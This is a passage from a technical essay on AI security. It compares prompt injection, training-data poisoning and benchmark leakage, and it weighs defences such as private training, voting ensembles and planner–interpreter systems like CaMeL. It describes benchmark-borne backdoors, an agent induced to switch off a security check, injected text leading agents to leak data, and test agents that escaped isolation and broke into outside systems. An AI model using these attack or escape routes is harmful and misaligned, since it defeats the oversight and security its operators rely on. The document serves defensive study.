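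None of the three hypothetical fixes would end all three failures. Someone who believes in a single cause could reply that each fix treats only a symptom. An infection can cause both a cough and a fever, and cough medicine won't lower the fever. On this view, the underlying fault is that text reaches the model without a reliable record of where it came from.

If every token carried an unforgeable record of who wrote it, and both the model and the training program could read that record, it would help most against prompt injection, because a command's authority depends on who gave it. The model would still have to act on the record. The rotated models in *ASIDE* followed many injected commands even though their vectors clearly separated instructions from data.

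If a shop listed a false wattage, a record of the source would identify the shop but wouldn't show whether the figure was right. For a poisoned document, it would identify someone the developer doesn't know, as it would for most of the web. A record showing that a document came from a benchmark would let a developer exclude it, but a physics textbook that gives the boiling point of water on Everest would look like any other textbook. Whether that passage spoils a test depends on the test's questions, which may not have been written yet.

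### Knowing what to mark, and making the mark bind

A mark can therefore fail because nobody knows which text needs it, or because the mark doesn't control what happens to the text. The table separates these two problems.

| Text | Does anyone know which text to mark? | Does the mark bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Command on a retrieved page | Mostly. The software knows that it fetched the page | Weakly. The role tag competes with the wording |
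| False claim on a retrieved page | Seldom. The software knows the source but not whether the claim is true | Weakly, and a stronger mark would suppress true claims too |
| Poisoned training document | Seldom. Poison can look like ordinary text | Yes, if the developer drops the document or masks all of it |
| Published test questions and answers | Yes. Their owner can add a canary string | Only if the developer filters for it and copies keep it |
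| Document that a test draws on | Often not until someone writes the test | It could, but developers usually want models to learn from such documents |
| Answer page on the web | Often only after the test, from the record of the run | Yes, if the examiner can block the page |

Prompt injection is mainly a problem of getting the model to respect the label that shows where text came from. The software can label a whole web page as tool output without knowing which sentence is hostile, because nothing on the page has the authority to give commands. The source is usually clear, then, but the model may still do what the page tells it. There are exceptions, such as the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft's researchers found on other companies' websites, which put a company's words into the user's own message.

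Poisoning is nearly the reverse. A training program can enforce a mark completely by masking the whole document, but developers lack a way to find the poison. The filters that Draganov and colleagues tested missed nearly all of it.

When test questions are published, the test's owner knows exactly which text to mark, but only the model's developer can keep it out of training. The two therefore have to cooperate to prevent leakage, and no change to the model's attention or embeddings would solve the problem. The other leakage routes that Angulo and colleagues describe are even harder to block, because the text is legitimate and often useful.

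To help people build defences, a common cause has to be more specific than "text affects the model". The table suggests that the three failures share a background condition, the lack of a built-in mark, but that adding one would still leave a different obstacle in each case.

### A benchmark that carries a backdoor

Test-set leakage and poisoning can still occur together. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) describes a backdoor attack in which the poisoned data has to raise a model's score on a benchmark, so that developers have a reason to use it. An ordinary backdoor leaves the model's normal scores unchanged.

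They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, which have about 3 and 4 billion parameters, on three tasks. The first was answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with 5 per cent of the data poisoned to plant a backdoor that made the model choose a particular option. The second was judging the sentiment of tweets, with 10 per cent poisoned so that the model would call a tweet on a particular topic negative. The third was answering harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse, with 2 per cent poisoned so that the model would refuse such requests on certain subjects.

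Each row of the table covers three tasks and two models, and the whole table covers 30 configurations. The developer trained on the data in the first column.

| Training data | Gain on the benchmark, in percentage points | Attack success rate, in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training set, with the test left untouched | 2.3 to 37.3 | 91.7 to 100 |
| The poisoned test itself | 19.4 to 53.2 | 87.3 to 100 |
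| New examples that a language model generated from the poisoned test | 19.2 to 42.8 | 94.3 to 100 |
| The same, after removing examples very similar to the test | 17.5 to 42.1 | 90.3 to 100 |
| Poisoned training set that shares an artificial cue with the test | 14.8 to 46.8 | 82.3 to 100 |

All 30 configurations improved on the benchmark and acquired the backdoor. The gains are less surprising than they look because, for the multiple-choice questions and the tweets, Wu and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, and training on a task usually improves performance on it. The comparison shows that the poison didn't cancel the benefit of the clean examples, but not that the poison caused the gains.

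The evidence is also limited because Wu and colleagues ran each configuration only once and did not test whether real developers would adopt the data. When they trained on preferences between answers instead of the answers themselves, the backdoor succeeded at most 30 per cent of the time.

Two filters, one for odd examples and one for badly predicted ones, found almost none of the poison. With false alarms limited to 5 per cent, one caught 2.8 per cent of the poisoned multiple-choice questions and none of the poisoned examples for the other tasks. The poisoned examples looked more ordinary than the clean ones. After two rounds of training, the model predicted their answers so well that reversing the second filter to flag well-predicted examples instead would have separated them from the clean ones almost perfectly. Wu and colleagues suggest this reversal as a possible defence, but a developer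 would have to know in advance whether the model would predict poisoned examples better or worse than clean ones.

### A shared mechanism or a shared supply route

In the first row of the BenchDoor table, no test question reached the training data, so there was no leakage. The developer poisoned the model while improving its score on an uncontaminated test. The attack exploits the developer's wish for a higher score and uses the same techniques as any other backdoor.

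The connection is closer when the developer trains on the poisoned test. The model memorises the ordinary questions, which inflates its score, and it learns the backdoor in the same training steps. For the multiple-choice questions and the tweets, the altered benchmark counts the attacker's answer as correct, so a single poisoned example can both plant part of the backdoor and raise the score. This can account for at most 5 points of the gain on the multiple-choice questions and 10 on the tweets, given the share of each test that was poisoned. The rest of the gains, which were 40 points or more, must have come from the ordinary questions. On the task of answering harmless requests, the two effects conflict, because a refusal lowers the score.

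Poisoning and leakage through training share a mechanism, the update that makes a training document's tokens more probable. A model also learns grammar and arithmetic through this update, so sharing it doesn't make one failure a form of the other. Prompt injection doesn't share the mechanism, because an injected command works without the model being trained on it.

A related attack used a benchmark to reach its target without changing any parameters. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) studied coding agents that test themselves on a benchmark and then rewrite their own instructions and tools to do better. They built exercises that an agent could pass only by switching off a security check on web connections. Hyperagents, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, then wrote itself instructions that frequently led it to switch off the check in later, ordinary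 tasks.

The attack failed on another agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine, until the researchers altered one of its internal prompts, which had told it to look for general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks. But once an agent had picked up the habit, further rounds of self-improvement on a clean benchmark often did not remove it.

Perfect obedience to authority would not have prevented this, because the agent was trying to pass the tests, as its developer had asked. A filter on the model's training data would not have prevented it either, because the model was not being trained. By the end, the agent had written the harmful line into its own instructions, so a role tag that recorded the immediate author would have given the line more authority than the benchmark had.

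Roesner and Kohno's attack and BenchDoor both rely on someone who offers a benchmark or its training data to a developer seeking better scores. One attack then works through the model's parameters and the other through text that an agent keeps for later use. They are good evidence of a shared supply route, and a developer could check it without knowing which attack to expect.

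## Could one defence serve all three stages?

Checking who supplied a benchmark or dataset helps only if the developer knows which suppliers to distrust. Two other kinds of defence don't depend on that knowledge. One caps how much any single piece of text can change the outcome, whatever the text contains. The other uses ordinary software around the model to block harmful results when text fools the model.

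### A cap on what one record can change

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the outcome of a computation. Researchers developed it to protect people whose details are in a dataset, but it restricts a poisoned or leaked record in the same way. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A training procedure is differentially private if, for every possible set of outcomes,

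P(outcome after training on D) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome after training on D′)

An outcome can be anything someone could check about the finished model, such as whether it contains a certain backdoor. The probabilities come from random choices during training, and the developer sets the number ε. If ε were zero, the record could not change the probability of any outcome.

An attacker who changes k records can shift the probability further. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) derives the limit by changing one record at a time. Each change multiplies the probability by at most e^ε, so k changes multiply it by at most e^(kε). These sums illustrate the formula and are not measurements:

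| Records changed | Largest factor at ε = 1 | Largest factor at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.01 |
| 10 | about 22,000 | 1.1 |
| 250 | about 4 × 10¹⁰⁸ | 12 |

Suppose training without a certain leaked test item has a 10 per cent chance of producing a model that answers it correctly. Under differential privacy with ε = 1, adding the item can raise that chance to at most 27 per cent, which is a useful limit. But Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor, and for 250 records the limit is the original chance multiplied by a number with 109 digits. No probability can exceed 1, so this limit rules nothing out. At ε = 0.01 the limit for 250 records would be useful again, since a backdoor with a one-in-a-million chance of arising without the poison would have at most about a 12-in-a-million chance with it.

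To get such a guarantee, the training program computes a separate gradient for each record at each training step, shortens any gradient above a fixed length, sums the gradients and adds random noise. The shortening, called clipping, limits how far one record can push the parameters, and the noise hides most of the record's remaining influence.

### A model trained this way

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with one billion parameters that Google trained entirely under differential privacy. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with ε at most 2. One sequence can therefore multiply the probability of any given training outcome by at most e², or about 7.4, plus an allowance of about one in nine billion.

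The guarantee is weaker for a whole document, because the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times and each copy counts as a separate record. For a document that fills one sequence, seven copies give a factor of e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments contained about 420,000 tokens, enough to fill more than 400 sequences, so the factor would be above e⁸⁰⁰. So VaultGemma's guarantee gives no protection against that attack, although nobody has reported trying the attack on the model.

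Sinha and colleagues did find a practical benefit. They took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50, exactly or with small differences. They detected no memorised text, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorised some. But they had removed known test questions from the training data, so they didn't rely on privacy to prevent leakage.

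Training with privacy greatly reduced VaultGemma's accuracy. It scored 51.8 per cent on a set of easy science questions, compared with 71.3 per cent for Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without privacy. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the scores were 11.2 and 39.8 per cent. Part of the gap probably comes from Gemma 3's newer design and training recipe. Still, Sinha and colleagues judged VaultGemma about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. The large loss on TriviaQA is to be expected, because the method stops a model from learning much from any one document and many facts appear in only a few. An ε of 0.01 would be 200 times stricter than the one used for VaultGemma.

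### Private training against a backdoor

The guarantee covers the worst case, and a real attack may do less damage. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B to classify text as positive or negative, using 67,349 examples, some of which contained a meaningless trigger and the attacker's chosen label. The table shows the attack success rate, in per cent.

| Poisoned examples | Ordinary training | Private, ε = 8 | Private, ε = 1 |
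|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 67 | 98.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 673 | 99.95 | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| 3,367 | 100 | 97.3 | 98.6 |

Differentially private training nearly eliminated a backdoor planted with 67 examples but had almost no effect on one planted with 3,367. It lowered accuracy on clean text by up to 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and up to 7.6 points at ε = 1.

Waheed and colleagues attribute this to the group bound, and the protection does weaken as the amount of poison grows. But the bound can't explain why the defence sometimes worked. With 67 poisoned examples, it allows a factor of e⁶⁷ at ε = 1 and e⁵³⁶ at ε = 8, both far too large to rule out the backdoor. Clipping and noise evidently suppressed this attack more than the bound guarantees, so a developer can't count on the same result against a different attack. Earlier findings are also mixed. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent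 Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) reports that one team found some protection against certain poisoning attacks but little against backdoors, and that Jagielski and Oprea concluded that differential privacy cannot itself serve as a defence against poisoning.

ONION, a much simpler defence that Waheed and colleagues also tested, did better against the larger attacks. It uses a language model to detect and delete words that don't fit their context. It removed the unusual trigger every time, which kept the attack's success rate between 6.8 and 8.3 per cent at every quantity of poison. It would presumably fail if the trigger were an ordinary request, such as one for a poem.

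Private training has no effect on a page that the finished model reads. A developer could apply the same limit to the context, so that no retrieved page could change the probability of any answer by more than a factor of e^ε. But this would restrict useful pages as much as harmful ones. Suppose a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of stating the Larkfield kettle's correct price without the shop's page. At ε = 1, reading the page could raise that to at most 2.7 in a thousand, so the assistant could no longer compare kettles.

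### Voting among separately trained models

Partition-and-vote limits each training record's influence without adding noise. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split a training set into separate parts, trained one model on each, and had the models vote on every answer. They assigned each record to a part using a hash function, a fixed formula that turns the record's content into a number. Because the assignment depended only on that content, an attacker could not move existing records by adding new ones. Each added record could change only one part, and so only one vote.

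Changing one vote can cut the winner's lead by two, because the winner loses a vote and a rival gains it. If the lead is more than 2k votes, k poisoned records cannot change the result. This holds whatever the records contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poison.

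The guarantee is limited by the quality of the separate models, each of which learns from a small share of the data. On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added training images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs that is much harder to classify, they could guarantee it for the same share against nine.

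If the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' attack all went into different parts, the vote would need a lead of more than 500, so the developer would have to train more than 500 models even if they always agreed. If they usually split 80 to 20, the developer would need more than 833. The largest training set in the experiments had 260 billion tokens and produced a model with 13 billion parameters. Divided among 501 models, it would give each about 519 million tokens, enough for 26 million parameters by the same rule of 20 tokens per parameter. These sums illustrate the worst case, in which a single poisoned document can make a model vote however the attacker likes. In the experiments, even 100 documents failed to plant the backdoor.

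A better method than partition-and-vote might not withstand much more poison. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any training method can withstand. If the conjecture is true, partition-and-vote comes within a constant factor of that limit when it trains each model in the most data-efficient way.

Fine-tuning needs far less data and computing power than pre-training, so voting is more practical there. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a small open model on each. For half of the test requests, they could prove that an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the ensemble call a different tool. The ensemble chose the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per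 cent for the model without fine-tuning. The guarantee doesn't mean that the chosen tool is right, and it doesn't cover poison in the pre-training data, which all 500 copies share.

Running the models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per request instead of 0.3. Running them in parallel on enough processors would remove the delay, but it would still be expensive.

Longer text is harder to protect because the models vote on every token, and each token depends on the ones before it. With 20 models fine-tuned on preferences between answers, plain voting guaranteed only about the first six tokens of an answer against one poisoned example, and less than one token on average against nine. In practice, voting worked much better than it was guaranteed to. When Ghitu and Wicker used a known attack to poison a tenth of the preference data, far more than any guarantee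 covered, the attack succeeded at most 48.9 per cent of the time against a single model and at most 5.7 per cent against the 20 voting together.

Voting could also suppress leaked test answers. If one document contains the answer to a test question, only the model trained on that document can memorise it, and the others will outvote that model unless they can reach the answer without the document. Levine and Feizi's hash function would send exact copies of a document to the same part of the training data, so a hundred copies would still change only one vote. Reworded copies would land in different parts and could change more votes. Voting would equally suppress any legitimate fact that appears in only one document.

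### Voting among retrieved passages

The same method works on text that a model reads after training. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed RobustRAG, which gives each retrieved passage, or small group of passages, to the model separately and then combines the answers. In one version, the software counts how many answers contain each keyword, discards the rare keywords, and asks the model to write a final answer from the rest without seeing the passages again. A hostile passage can spoil the answer drawn from its own group but cannot affect how the model reads the other groups.

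Suppose ten passages each yield one answer, and the right answer wins the vote 8 to 2. If an attacker corrupts two of the eight passages that support it, the right answer still wins 6 to 4, but corrupting a third produces a tie. Voting among passages takes far less compute than voting among trained models, because one model can read all ten passages in turn.

On a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG got 71 per cent right without an attack, slightly more than the 69 per cent for ordinary retrieval. For 38 per cent of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay right whatever an attacker wrote in one of the ten passages. They also tested actual attacks, including injected commands and false statements, and RobustRAG reduced the attacks' success rate from over 90 per cent to about 10 per cent.

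The method relies on useful passages outnumbering hostile ones. Xiang and colleagues think this is realistic for web search, where an attacker can rarely take over most of the top results. But the attack in *PoisonedRAG* planted five passages for each question, enough to tie a vote among ten passages if the search returned all five. Many questions also have only one good source. If the Larkfield's wattage appears only on the shop's page, the correct answer gets only one vote.

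Voting among passages doesn't address test-set leakage. It keeps out wrong answers that few sources support, but the answer on a leaked page is usually right, and other pages may well contain the same answer.

### A planner that never reads the page

Software outside the model can enforce limits that don't depend on how many sources agree. In 2023, Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, in which one model plans and another reads. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind built on this pattern in 2025 with CaMeL, a system in which the planning model writes a program. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the Larkfield's price on the shop's website and email it to Sam.

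1. The planner, a model that receives only the user's request and a description of the tools, writes a short program. It fetches the page, extracts the price and emails the price to Sam.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the page and stores the text where the planner cannot read it.
3. The interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which can read it and return a price but cannot call any tools.
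4. The interpreter records that the price came from an untrusted page. Before it sends the email, it checks this record against a security policy.

If the page contains an order to forward the user's mail, the planner never reads it. The quarantined model may produce output that follows the order, but it has no email tool. The program has no step that forwards mail, and nothing on the page can add one, so the protection doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack.

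The page can still affect what goes into the existing steps. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that separating instructions from data would not be enough, because harmful data can still reach a tool's arguments, the values a program passes to it. In the kettle example, the quarantined model might return a false price, or a message asking Sam to pay a stranger, and the email tool would send it in the user's name. If the user had asked the assistant to email the shop, and the program took the address from the page, an attacker could choose the recipient.

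### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control deals with this by labelling every piece of data and keeping the labels attached as a program uses the data. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind. A summary based on the shop's public, untrusted page and the user's private, trusted bank statement is therefore untrusted and private. A policy can then forbid paying an account whose number came from an untrusted source, or emailing private data to someone who may not read it.

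*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that applies such labels to an agent working step by step. If the planner read an untrusted email directly, its whole context would become untrusted, and the software would refuse any risky tool call from then on. FIDES therefore puts the email in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. If the planner needs to know something about the email, a quarantined model can answer in a restricted format, such as yes or no. An attacker may be able to change the answer from yes to no but cannot use it to give the planner instructions.

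Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as banking and messaging while some of the text they retrieve contains injections. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack and completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more when both used OpenAI's o1. Without policies, some attacks got through, even though FIDES still hid untrusted text from the planner.

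Labels are hard to keep precise when data passes through a language model. Nobody can yet tell which parts of the input influenced a given output, so the software has to treat the output as if all of them did. After a few steps, nearly everything may be labelled both untrusted and private, and a strict policy will then block nearly everything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this "label explosion" and the writing of policies as unsolved problems. A rule against sharing sensitive data is easy to state in English, but a program needs an exact specification of which data is sensitive and who may have it. If another language model decides this instead, the protection again depends on a model's judgement.

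### The price of strict policies

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured how CaMeL's policies affect its ability to complete tasks. They ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. Turning the policies on reduced successful runs from 32 to 18 of 48 with GPT-5.2, and from 34 to 18 of 48 with MiMo-v2.5. The sample is small, but a separate system, TypeGuard, showed a similar drop on AgentDojo's messaging tasks, from 15 to 8 of 21 completed, when its policies were turned on.

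Many of the lost tasks require an agent to act on untrusted data, for example by paying a bill according to a file. Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, lets the planner mark a particular piece of such data as trusted in advance, which they call endorsement. With its policies always on, Randori completed 31 to 36 of 48 runs, depending on the model, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. But about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack were easy to resist, because the attack needed a tool that the user's task would never call.

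Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Endorsement let the attacker's request through, but without endorsement the agent could not have done the task. Labels can't resolve this conflict because the user had delegated the decision to a file that an attacker could change.

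Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program marks a customer as rich, then removes the mark if the balance is low. For a rich customer the removal never happens, so CaMeL doesn't label the mark as private, even though the mark reveals that the balance isn't low. Garby and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to prove that Randori's interpreter closes such gaps. Another successor, *CaMeLoT* (2026), adds temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events, to verify plans before they run.

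The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without any policies. One searched a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. An injected command in the database had no effect on the first agent or the coordinator. But the coordinator included the database's text in its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent then emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft's researchers found on other companies' websites exploited a similar mistake by passing off a company's words as the user's.

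Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels between agents. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0 per cent with the separate channels. On this benchmark alone, the gap between agents would seem negligible. Agents completed fewer tasks with the separate channels, but the drop was smaller with stronger models.

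Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because a planner that never sees it has to prepare for whatever might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a complete program with a branch for each likely situation. The programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo. The protected agents kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models.

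Even so, an attacker could steer an agent down one of the permitted branches. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it because its program included a step for dismissing such notices. A policy could hardly prevent this, because a click at a given position on the screen could do anything.

### Outside controls at the other stages

A monitor that blocks a forbidden action does so whatever led the model to request it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats the model as untrusted and does not assume it is free of backdoors. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents, which ran an attacker's command when a trigger appeared, could do no harm if the surrounding software refused to run that command. Hiding web pages from the planner would not be enough, because the trigger can occur in the user's own request, but the check on each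 tool call would still apply. Garby and colleagues' proof covers even a fully compromised model, as long as its plan endorses nothing.

But such a monitor controls the model's actions, not its writing, so it would let through gibberish after a trigger, a poem that mentions the attacker's chosen animal, or a biased recommendation of a kettle. It would also let through a memorised test answer, since the examiner wants the model to write an answer.

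Isolating a test run is the same kind of control, with a policy that the agent must not reach the answers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how this failed at OpenAI. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could use a shared software package service. They used it to communicate between supposedly separate runs and to send requests to the internet. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, without any outside attacker directing them. The package service was a confused deputy, because it made requests on the agents' behalf that they weren't allowed to make themselves.

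*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the barrier failed because it was incomplete, not because no barrier will hold a capable model. Nothing checked the requests that went through the package service. That is a fair account of this failure, but it also shows how much a developer has to get right, since every shared service that an agent can reach is part of the boundary.

Before training, the equivalent control is choosing which documents to admit. A document that is left out cannot affect the model, whether it contains poison or leaked test questions, which is stronger protection than differential privacy or voting provides. But the developer has to know what to exclude. Canary strings can identify test questions, but poison can look ordinary enough to pass the filters that Draganov and colleagues tested. A developer could instead admit only documents cryptographically signed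 by a known publisher, but a signature only proves where a document came from, so a signed document could still be unsafe.

Security specialists already class prompt injection and training poisoning differently. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, match ten common risks of language models with older types of software weakness. They group prompt injection with SQL injection and confused deputies, and data poisoning with failures to verify that data is authentic. Their list does not include test-set leakage.

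### Defences by stage

| Defence | Poisoned training text | Text the model reads in use | Test answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training | Guarantee against a few records; sometimes works against more | No protection | Limits what a few copies in training can add; no effect on answers found during the test | Lower accuracy, especially on factual questions |
| Voting among trained models | Guarantee if the lead is more than twice the number of poisoned records | No protection | Outvotes a few leaked copies; no effect on answers found during the test | Hundreds of models, each trained on little data |
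| Voting among retrieved passages | No protection | Guarantee for some questions if few passages are corrupt | Little protection, since leaked answers are usually right | Loses facts that only one page contains |
| Separate planner with information-flow control | Blocks forbidden actions but not harmful text | Guarantee on which actions can run and which labelled data they can use; false data can still mislead | Helps only if the policy blocks access to the answers | Fewer tasks completed; someone has to write the policies |
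| Isolated test runs | No protection | Blocks outside pages during the test | Stops agents looking up answers if the isolation is complete; no effect on memorised answers | Cannot test research on the live web |
| Control over the training set | Complete for excluded documents, but poison is hard to find | No protection | Complete for excluded documents; no effect on answers found during the test | Loses useful text |
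| Training or redesigning the model to separate instructions from data | No protection against poison that works by example | Fewer injections succeed, but no guarantee; little effect on false claims | No protection | Some loss of usefulness |
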